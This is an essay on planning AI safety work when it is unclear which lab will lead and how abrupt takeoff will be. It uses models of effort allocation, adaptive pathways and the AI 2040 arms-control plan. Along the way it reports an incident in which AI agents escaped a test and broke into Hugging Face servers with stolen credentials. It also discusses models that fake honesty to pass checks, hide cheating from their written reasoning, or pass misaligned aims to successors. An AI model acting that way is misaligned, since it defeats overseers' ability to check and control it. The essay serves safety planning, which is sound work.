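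A lead can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the quality of a lab's research. The June order took Anthropic's best models away from foreign employees who might have used them in their work, though it didn't forbid the company from training new ones. If investors lost confidence, a company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might have to sell them. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines that by 2035 a burst bubble may have eliminated the companies that moved first.

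### Work that any lab can adopt

Researchers can avoid much of this risk by doing work that is useful whichever lab leads, such as open software for testing models and published methods for monitoring AI agents. Norms can also spread between companies. Ord wants AI researchers to see it as morally wrong to make a model's reasoning unreadable for a modest gain in efficiency. He points out that the labs already seem reluctant to do this, and suggests strengthening the norm with agreements between companies and protection for whistleblowers.

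General work still has to reach the lab that needs it. Suppose three labs are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. A team inside one of them has a 90% chance of getting its method adopted there and no effect elsewhere, so its method has a 30% chance of protecting that system. A team that publishes a method for everyone does better if each lab has more than a 30% chance of adopting it. If the inside team's lab instead has a 60% chance of building the system, the inside team's chance of protecting it rises to 54%, and the published method needs more than a 54% chance of adoption at each lab to do better.

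These figures are invented and based on the assumption that only one lab's system will be dangerous. If several labs build dangerous systems within months of one another, protecting one leaves the others unprotected, which is a reason to favour work that everyone can use.

The two kinds of work overlap, however. Balesni was working across companies on commitments to keep AI open to monitoring, which any lab could adopt. But he was doing so from a position at OpenAI, which he lost when he was dismissed. General work often needs someone with access to a good model, and someone inside each lab to argue for using the result.

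### The case for betting on one lab anyway

People who concentrate on one lab can reply that they have to be inside it to influence it. Decisions about how to train a model or whether to release it often depend on details that outsiders don't have, and executives are more likely to trust a colleague than an outside author. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up research, and one-week visits to eleven different companies would probably have produced much less.

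Spreading effort across labs can also leave every group too small. If a useful monitoring team needs at least ten people, twelve researchers can form one at a single lab, but they may achieve almost nothing if split evenly among three. Other labs can follow the example of a method that works at one leading lab, so work concentrated there may still benefit the rest.

This argument is convincing for people who already have unusual access or the trust of a lab's leaders. It is weaker for someone choosing where to start, because the choice also affects how freely they can speak. Ord worries that people in AI safety will sacrifice their principles to please whichever companies are currently ahead. He advises them to be less willing to compromise their values for whoever now controls companies and governments, since both may have changed by the time it matters. He also thinks that the longer transformative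 AI takes, the more likely it is that a national or international project will displace the leading companies.

One of today's three leading labs may well lead in 2028, so someone whose work will produce results by then can reasonably choose one and accept the risk. A ten-year plan that depends on one company's current management is much harder to defend.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

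How much the leading lab matters depends on the shape of takeoff. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. In 2025 the research institute Forethought distinguished three types, based on what AI is improving.

| Type | What AI improves | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Perhaps a single lab, using chips it already has |
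| AI technology | Software and the design of chips | Chip designers and manufacturers too |
| Full stack | Software, chip designs and the production of chips | Many industries, probably in several countries |

A software explosion could be the most abrupt, because a lab can change its code in a day, while making a new chip takes many months and building a factory takes years. The other two would start more slowly but could still become very fast, and they would spread power more widely. A plan aimed at one lab covers most of what matters in a software explosion, but much less in a full-stack one, where chipmakers and governments would have more control.

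Whether software alone can cause an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research doubles. If efficiency determines how many AI researchers a lab can run, and nothing else limits progress, then with r at 2 each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. With r at 1 every doubling takes equally long, and with r at 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that estimates from past research leave a good chance that r is above 1, although it could be below.

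The same article cites a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought that such an explosion would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and could compress as many as ten. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also expect it to be large but bounded. Ord thinks AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion, because progress may flatten as research gets more complex. But he considers one credible enough to prepare for, and warns that even a temporary acceleration would be dangerous.

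### What a planner loses when takeoff is abrupt

Ord sees four dangers in AI that improves itself. Safety research could fall behind, a misaligned model could pass its aims on to its successors, society could miss the smaller failures that would have warned it, and the first lab to benefit could gain an overwhelming lead. All four are worse if growth is abrupt.

| | Gradual takeoff | Abrupt takeoff |
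|---|---|---|
| Time to correct mistakes | Developers can find a flaw and fix it before abilities change much | Several new models may be in use before anyone finds the flaw |
| Warning from smaller failures | Weaker systems usually fail first, with limited harm | The first serious failure may involve a system that nobody can stop |
| AI doing alignment research | People can check each generation before relying on it | Each generation may help build the next before people have checked it |
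| The leader's advantage | Stays about the same size | Grows quickly |

In a fast takeoff, AI could advance much faster than institutions can respond. The appeals court ruled on Anthropic's exclusion 206 days after Hegseth's formal decision of March 3. If three years of AI progress happened in one year, AI would advance by 1.7 years in that time, and if ten years happened in one, it would advance by 5.6 years. The judges would be ruling on contracts for long-obsolete models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years, governments will face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

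Ord compares the loss of warnings with the history of cars and guns, where people met weaker versions first and learned from harm they could manage. People have already had some warnings of this kind from AI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August, while the models involved were still close to the best available. If progress had been ten times faster, the report would have described systems more than a year out of date.

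A gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee that people will learn from such failures. After a long series of incidents with little lasting harm, the public might conclude that AI accidents are tolerable. But people can correct that mistake if they have enough time, which is the main reason for a safety planner to prefer slow growth.

### A plan that needs months

Several labs intend to use AI to do much of their alignment research once it is good enough. Rob Wiblin's interview with Ajeya Cotra describes a plan to wait for "crunch time", when AI starts to speed up its own development, and then move AI labour from improving AI to making it safe. The plan is attractive because a lab could run many thousands of AIs as researchers. It is also a little strange, because the lab would be relying on AI it doesn't yet trust to do the work of making AI trustworthy.

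The times below are rough guesses, but they show which parts of the plan depend on a gradual takeoff.

| Step | Time needed | What happens if growth is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the AI researchers are honest | Months | New models replace them before the tests finish |
| Produce ideas and run small experiments | Weeks | This gets much faster |
| Judge results that no program can score | Months | People become the bottleneck, or trust AI to judge |
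| Train a new model with the results and study it | Months | A rival may not wait |
| Move chips and AI labour to safety | A single decision | The lab can still do this, but it costs the most |

Suppose an alignment project would take people 12 months, with eight months of coding and experiments and four months of judging the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster but doesn't speed up the judging, the project takes 4.8 months, which is 2.5 times faster. But if AI abilities are also advancing three times as fast as before, the safety researchers still lose ground, because during the project those abilities advance as much as they used to in 14.4 months, rather than 12.

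The same bottleneck could also slow capability research. If people have to judge which experiments are worth running, AI won't speed it up much, and takeoff will stay gradual until AI has good judgement of its own. But this only partly solves the problem. Capability researchers can often use a benchmark to see whether a change worked, but alignment is harder to test because a model that has learned to look honest may pass the same tests as one that is honest. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement suggests that AI could speed up capability research more than alignment research, at least for a while.

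Mistakes can also pass from one generation to the next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each model helps train its successor and each generation has a 2% chance of a dangerous flaw getting past the checks. The chance of at least one such flaw over five generations is about 10%. If hurried checks raise the chance per generation to 10%, the five-generation chance rises to about 41%. An early error would be the worst, because every later model could inherit it.

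The final step, moving AI labour to safety, depends more on the lab than on the technology. According to Wiblin's interview with Cotra, no lab has committed to moving any particular share of its AI labour. A company that intended to could change its mind when it saw a competitor two months behind.

### When a two-month lead becomes a large one

A two-month lead has a very different value in a steady takeoff than in an accelerating one. Suppose one number measures the ability of a lab's AI, and a second lab follows the same course two months later. In the steady takeoff, ability doubles every four months. In the accelerating takeoff, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before.

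| Months since the leader started | Leader's ability relative to the follower, steady growth | The same with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 14 | 1.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 15 | 1.4 times | 14 times |

By month 15 the leader's ability is doubling about every nine days. The formula would make that ability infinite at month 16, so growth has to slow before then, perhaps because of a shortage of chips. Even so, two labs that looked almost equal in the first few months could be far apart in ability a year later. Under steady growth, someone choosing between them could mostly ignore which was ahead.

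But the leader doesn't gain any more time to spend on safety. If it stops, the follower will still catch up in two months. A careful lab in first place could pause for longer only by persuading its rivals to stop too, or by using its enormous advantage in ability to stop them, which many people would consider a danger in itself.

Several things could keep the gap smaller than in the table. Employees change companies, rivals copy published methods, and spies steal unpublished ones. A follower with more chips might also grow faster than the leader once both use AI to do research. Governments are also likely to intervene. The US removed Anthropic's best models from the market within hours over a much smaller concern. Ord argues that a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI would have a strong reason to attack first.

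Betting on one lab is most valuable when growth is abrupt, because a lab with a slight lead could end up making decisions for everyone. It is also riskiest then, because the winner might be whichever lab happened to be two months ahead when the acceleration began, and the lead has changed hands more often than every two months.

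## Choosing safety work when the path is uncertain

A safety team that can't tell which lab will lead, or how abruptly AI will improve, still has to decide what to work on this year. Some of its decisions would be the same on every path. For the rest, it can assume the present path will continue, build general resources first, divide its effort among several paths, change plans when a signal appears, or try to change the path itself.

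### Decisions that need only the trend

To check whether a decision requires forecasting the path, a planner can hold the trend fixed and vary the path. Suppose AI keeps getting more capable, but another design replaces LLMs, another lab takes the lead, or takeoff is abrupt. If the best choice is the same in each case, the planner can make the decision from the trend alone.

| Decision | Another design | Another leading lab | Abrupt takeoff |
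|---|---|---|---|
| Start safety work now or later | Now | Now | Now |
| Train more safety researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some will be ready too late |
| Automate the review of what AI agents do | Yes | Yes | Yes, and sooner |
| Build tools that read chains of thought | Perhaps not | Yes, if that lab's models reason legibly | Only if the tools are ready in time |
| Which lab to work with | Little change | Changes | Matters more |
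| A three-year project or a six-month one | Little change | Little change | Six months |

Deciding whether to automate the review of AI agents' work requires knowing only the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a company's agent activity grows at that rate and people check a fixed share of it, the company will need 4.6 times as many reviewers after one year and 21 times as many after two. It can't keep hiring at that pace, so software will have to do most of the checking. But a team building that software needs to know what the agents' records will look like, which depends on the path the technology takes.

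The trend is also enough to show that the work is urgent. In his Forethought essay, Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines have become surprisingly short. Before ChatGPT, people who expected a long wait saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, but many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. New fields take about that long to build. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. So even fairly long timelines are a reason to start training people now.

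People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* notes that even relative sceptics of catastrophe now often expect AGI within ten years, but their views on policy are still far from those of people who are worried. A planner can infer from the trend that AI safety should grow as a field, but not how much money to move to it from other causes.

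### Betting on the present path

Christiano argued for working on existing methods partly by putting a limit on how much knowing the path could help. Suppose there are several possible designs, the most likely has a 40% chance, and alignment work on one is useless for the others. A researcher who works on the most likely design has a 60% chance of wasting the effort. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make an hour of work at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as valuable. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely design.

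A reader asked whether it should be the least likely design instead. The reader assumed that researchers split their effort in proportion to each design's probability. The least likely design would then receive the least work, so learning that it was the true one would help most. Christiano answered that he meant the expected value of the first hour of work, which would go to the most likely design. An unlucky researcher can lose far more than average, and a large group would want to cover several designs.

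He made two other arguments for starting early. Researchers learn more from a concrete system than from an imagined one, even if they are sure that at least one big change is coming. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it would if AI arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. An early arrival also makes it more likely that AI will be built with existing methods, since there is less time to replace them.

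In 2022, Karnofsky proposed a related method called *nearcasting*, which means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI will arrive in a world much like today's. In his example, a fictional company called Magma expects to build such a system within about a year, mainly by training it on human feedback. Planners can then ask what Magma should test and whether it should release the system. If they repeat the exercise every few years, they can see which conclusions change.

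Only some of that nearcast's assumptions have held up. Developers still use deep learning and still train models on feedback, though reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has become much more important. But Karnofsky also assumed that Magma could delay a release by 6 to 24 months without a less careful rival getting there first, and leads in 2026 have been closer to two months. He had warned that his scenario implied a faster takeoff than he expected. Even when a nearcast's assumptions about methods hold, the delay it recommends may be longer than any lab can take without losing its lead.

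There is more to do on the present path than there used to be. In 2016 Christiano wrote that nobody had an alignment method ready to implement. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in an interview that there is a lot of concrete work that people with many different skills could start on.

This abundance also makes the bet less attractive, because labs have commercial reasons to do some of the work themselves. A company that sells AI agents will want them to follow instructions whether or not a charity pays for the research. And although each funder may be making a sensible choice by betting on the most likely path, if they all do so, nobody prepares for the others.

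### Building general resources first

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues nearly the opposite. The further away a threat is in time, the harder it is to see its form or the best way to tackle it, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then find that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

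Ord recommended using the early years to build up resources that would be useful whatever the threat turned out to be, such as money, political influence and committed people. Some early work can also multiply later work, and he guessed that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred extra hours. Finding out early that a movement is heading in the wrong direction is valuable too, because fewer people then waste their careers.

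Ord gave one reason to start direct work early, which he called *serial depth*. Some projects have stages that can't overlap, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. But he was least sure of this factor, and the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

Ord's tenfold penalty is compatible with Christiano's limit. In 2016 Christiano claimed only that there was more than a 10% chance that AI would be built with existing methods, and at 10% his limit is also ten. If the chance is now 70%, which seems reasonable for AI that arrives in the next few years, the limit is only 1.4. Ord's penalty also covers other losses, such as working without the better tools that people will have later.

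The larger problem for Ord's advice is that there is now less time. In 2014 he relied on a survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large in three. Many forecasters now expect transformative AI within about three years, and a fund that is still waiting for the right project when it arrives will have achieved nothing.

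General resources are still useful if people can redirect them quickly. An engineer who has worked on both interpretability and evaluations can change projects in weeks, while using a donation to hire and train a team may take a year or more. Ord also allowed for some early research on specific risks, to find out which dangers are real and to make the field credible to other scientists. For those reasons, much of the alignment research of the 2010s was worth doing even if its technical results did not last.

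### Spreading effort over early and late dates

By 2026 Ord's advice had shifted from waiting to planning for a range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress, which is higher than the bar for AGI in many other forecasts.

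Dividing a forecast into US presidential terms shows why a single date is a poor basis for a plan. According to the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

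Ord uses his own probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive to decide whether slow projects are worthwhile. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Some five-year projects might lose half of theirs, but such a project can still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. His own example is Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined it.

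Suppose, for illustration, that a five-year project is worth 10 units if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise, while the best quick project is worth 5. The slow project has an expected value of 8 if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first, but only 4 if the chance is 60%. The argument for slow projects therefore works for Ord's distribution but often fails for someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, unless the slow project is far better than the alternative. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best only about half the time.

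An unfinished project may also be useful. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research agenda to AI researchers, who would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. So if AI arrives before the work is finished, less is lost with research than with a book, but only if people can trust those AIs to do the research honestly.

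For dividing effort between early and late dates, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by both its probability and its *leverage*, the impact that resources would have if the scenario came true. The figures below are invented.

| Transformative AI arrives | Probability | Share of effort if early work has three times the leverage, and late work a third | Share if all have equal leverage |
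|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 30% | 64% | 30% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 40% | 29% | 40% |
| After 2036 | 30% | 7% | 30% |

People usually argue that early scenarios have more leverage because fewer people are working on the problem now and society is less prepared. Forethought's note argues that this misses some major considerations in favor of late scenarios, such as the extra time a movement or institution would have to grow. So two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether most of the effort should go to the years before 2029.

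Ord wants people to specialise rather than each cover every date, so that someone with a rare chance to rise in government can take it while others work on next year's models. He thinks governments pay too little attention to early dates, while people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on them. He admits he can't see everyone's work well enough to be sure. Dividing effort by date is only a partial answer, because a team that is planning for 2030 still has to choose a method.

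### Dividing effort between two paths

Suppose AI will follow path A with probability 0.7 or path B with probability 0.3, and safety work for one path is useless on the other. Suppose also that its value is the square root of the effort, so four times the effort produces only twice the value. If a community puts a share x of its effort into A and the rest into B, the expected value is

0.7 × √x + 0.3 × √(1 − x)

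Putting everything into A gives 0.70. The best split, 84% for A and 16% for B, gives 0.76. Even a 50:50 split gives 0.71, because the first bit of effort on a neglected path adds much more than the last bit on a crowded one.

If a share t of A's work *transfers*, meaning that it keeps its value on path B, the effective effort on B is (1 − x) + t × x.

| Share of A's work that transfers | Best share of effort for A | Value of the best split | Value with everything on A |
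|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 14% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Putting everything into A is best once more than about 14% of the work transfers to B. The threshold is this low because the transferred work already gives B the equivalent of 14% of the community's effort, so B is no longer neglected. Moving 1% of the effort from A to B would then lose about as much on path A as it gained on path B, after allowing for B's lower probability. With more transfer, the move would be a net loss.

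The threshold depends heavily on the probabilities. If A had a 50% chance, concentrating on it would be best only if at least 38% of its work transferred. The threshold falls to 25% at a 60% chance and to about 1% at 90%. So when a modest amount of work transfers, concentrating on one path is justified only if that path is clearly more likely.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

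- **Gaps that transfer can't fill.** The model treats an hour of transferred work as equal to an hour of work designed for B. If B's systems don't reason in words, and safety depends on finding another way to monitor them, no amount of work on reading English sentences will be enough.
- **Transfer in the other direction.** If B's work also transfers to A at the same rate, the threshold rises from about 14% to 18%.
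- **Start-up costs.** With no transfer, if starting on B used up more than about 16% of the total effort before producing anything, concentrating on A would be best.
- **Different stakes.** If safety work mattered twice as much on B, perhaps because B's systems were more dangerous, the best split with no transfer would be 58% for A and 42% for B.
- **What other people are doing.** If the community already puts 95% of its effort into A and nothing transfers, one more person does nearly twice as much good on B.

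The last omission matters most to an individual, who can't decide how the community divides its work and can only add to one side. Someone who believes A is more likely might still be right to work on B.

Nobody has measured how much alignment work transfers, but a rough judgement is enough to use the model. Transfer is probably well above the 14% threshold for behavioural tests and may be below it for chain-of-thought monitoring. A community that spends most of its effort on behavioural tests can therefore reasonably concentrate on LLMs. If it relies on chain-of-thought monitoring instead, it needs a separate team working on what to do if that monitoring stops being possible.

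### Switching when a signal appears

The two-path example has only one decision, but a real team can change its plans as it learns more. Planners in other fields have developed methods for this. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed *robust decision making*, which starts from a proposed plan rather than a best guess about the future. Analysts run the plan through many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it to do acceptably in more of them.

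For example, a 50:50 split between paths A and B gives 0.71 whichever path occurs, while the 84:16 split gives 0.92 on A and 0.39 on B. The uneven split has a higher expected value if A's probability is above about 60%. A planner with little confidence in the 70% figure might therefore prefer an even split. Ord thinks it is a mistake to minimise regret rather than maximise impact, and by his standard the uneven split is better unless the planner actually believes that A's probability could easily be below 60%.

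Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed *adaptive pathways*, partly for Dutch water management. Engineers don't know how fast the sea will rise, so they plan a sequence of measures. They work out the conditions in which each measure will stop being good enough, decide what to monitor so that they notice in time, and choose beforehand what to do next. They can then postpone an expensive barrier while still planning for the possibility that they will need it.

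A safety team could do the same with AI. The thresholds in this table are only illustrations.

| What the team watches | Signal | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that a model's written reasoning doesn't mention | More than 30% of cases in two successive models | Moves half its monitoring staff to interpretability |
| The design of new models | A leading lab releases one that reasons mostly in internal numbers | Stops building tools that read text |
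| The pace of AI research | Outside evaluators find it has doubled because of AI | Drops projects that need more than six months |
| Access to the best models | A lab or government cuts it off for 60 days | Moves its experiments to open-weight models |

The team should choose these thresholds in advance. People who have spent two years on a method usually find reasons to continue, and a written threshold makes bad news harder to explain away.

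But a signal is useful only if it arrives early enough. If a team learns of a change three months late and then needs six months to hire and retrain people, it can adapt in time only if the danger comes more than nine months after the change. Gathering evidence takes time; METR's study of Anthropic, for instance, took eleven weeks. In an abrupt takeoff, the signal to switch could arrive at the same time as the danger. A team can partly solve this by preparing to switch beforehand, for example by keeping two interpretability researchers on a project that mainly uses chains of thought.

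Plans can also depend on how much political support there is for slowing down. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) matches four of his plans to the time developers would have for safety work.

| Plan | Who supports a slowdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, through strong cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
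| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none |

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed version of Plan C, including notes on which decisions a company should change if events don't go as expected. The detailed version is a very rough draft, and leads in 2026 have been at or below the short end of Plan C's range. But a company that has written down what it would do with three months, and what it would drop if it had only one, will waste less of the time it gets.

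### Steering towards a safer path

These strategies all involve predicting the path or reacting to it, but people can also try to change it. They may have the most influence early on, as the success of light-water reactors suggests. Ord's proposed norm against making AI reasoning unreadable is a small example of trying to change the path. If labs followed it, tools for reading chains of thought would stay useful for longer, and nobody would have to predict whether labs would abandon legible reasoning.

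Ord thinks people underestimate how well norms can work. Around 1900, many intellectuals assumed that societies would breed or engineer superior humans once they knew how. Scientists later learned much of what this would require, but hardly anyone tries it. This is mostly because researchers think it would be wrong, rather than because inspectors monitor every laboratory.

The comparison between human cloning and AI is imperfect because developers can make a model's reasoning less revealing by accident, whereas a scientist who clones a person knows it. Google did this in the training run where it mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacks to the written reasoning. Competition is also fiercer in AI, where a small gain in efficiency could be worth billions of dollars. The norm would work better if labs also measured how legible their models' reasoning is and published the results.

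Imperfect steering can be worthwhile, but it has to do more good than the direct work it replaces. In the two-path example with no transfer, putting a tenth of the effort into steering is worthwhile only if it raises A's probability from 70% to at least 77%. That calculation counts only the benefit of a more predictable path. If A is also safer than B, as legible reasoning probably is, a much smaller increase would be enough.

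The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo's team presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, which gives both countries time to make AI safe without fearing that the other will race ahead.

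Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They use customer records and inspections to find the existing chips. The planners expect to find about 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. They set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts.
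5. They spend years using those AIs, under close guard, to work on alignment.

Such a deal would change the design of AI as well as its timing, because labs would have less reason to give up readable chains of thought for a competitive advantage.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives four principles behind the plan: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread access to AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. Reversibility matters because computing power would keep accumulating during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed after several years, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore requires the countries to destroy data centres built under the deal if it breaks down.

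The planners also worry about going too slowly. Arms control agreements often fail, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran began to unravel after barely two years. Hidden chips are another reason for a deadline. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners calculate that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

That estimate depends heavily on how fast methods improve. A project with 1.5% of the chips has about a 67th of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, better methods would close the gap in about four years. Much of the past gain came from larger scale, which a small hidden project couldn't use, so closing the gap might take much longer. Even so, the deal would have to slow research on methods as well as count chips.

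In a forum debate about AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers could discover and publish a far more efficient algorithm, after which inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. The critic wanted to restrict what AI researchers may publish, whereas Plan A, the plan in *AI 2040*, calls for transparency. AI Futures Project replied that the plan already includes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant noted that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it. AI Futures Project accepts that a stricter alternative, Plan S, might even be better than its own plan.

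A reader of the original announcement objected that the plan assumes political leaders will see AI mainly as a dangerous race with China by 2028. Candidates competing for votes, the reader argued, might prefer something simpler, such as taking over the AI companies. The authors themselves put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

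The plan can still be worthwhile despite those figures. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. If we take the chance of catastrophe as 50% without a deal and 15% with one, then raising the deal's probability by one percentage point lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.35 percentage points. That would be a huge effect for the work of a few dozen people, though the estimate depends on guessed probabilities, and nobody knows how much work a one-point increase would take. Some of the work is useful even without a treaty. For example, devices that verify what a data centre is doing could help a government enforce its own laws.

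### Whether detailed scenarios mislead

One objection to *AI 2040* is that a story covering about 14 years in detail is almost certainly false. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. Readers may not notice this, because details make a story feel more plausible. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year for any reason. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break in relations would follow. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

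A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, notes that each scenario may have a low probability, and that thinking through contrasting extremes can lead people to make contingency plans early. Those plans can help even if events differ somewhat from the scenario.

Writing out a policy's steps can also expose its gaps. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reports that Kokotajlo's team calls this *scenario scrutiny*. A year-by-year account of how to "cooperate with China" has to include where the existing chips are, a detail that a short proposal can omit. The objections about hidden chips and efficient algorithms came from people who could examine specific steps.

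Readers are most likely to be misled when they see only one scenario, as with *AI 2027*. A set of contrasting scenarios reduces that risk. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five, including one in which capabilities level off. A planner can check a project against all five and drop it if it helps in only one, unless that one is unusually likely or dangerous.

*Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* describes the opposite mistake of concluding that there is no danger because one story of disaster has a flaw. Optimists can tell specific stories too, and critics can refute those just as easily. The essay recommends building scenarios around measurable trends, marking which parts are guesses, and working on problems that appear in most of the scenarios. For example, preventing the theft of a model matters whether the thief is a rival company, a foreign government or another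 AI.

The allocation example shows why planners need probabilities even if they use scenarios. With no transfer, the best share for path A is 84% if A has a 70% chance and 50% if the chances are equal, and no amount of detail about A will show which share is right. VipulNaik (2014), in *Claim*, proposed using scenarios instead of numerical forecasts for AI progress. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* is more moderate, treating scenarios as a complement to forecasting, useful for comparing strategies when forecasts aren't reliable.
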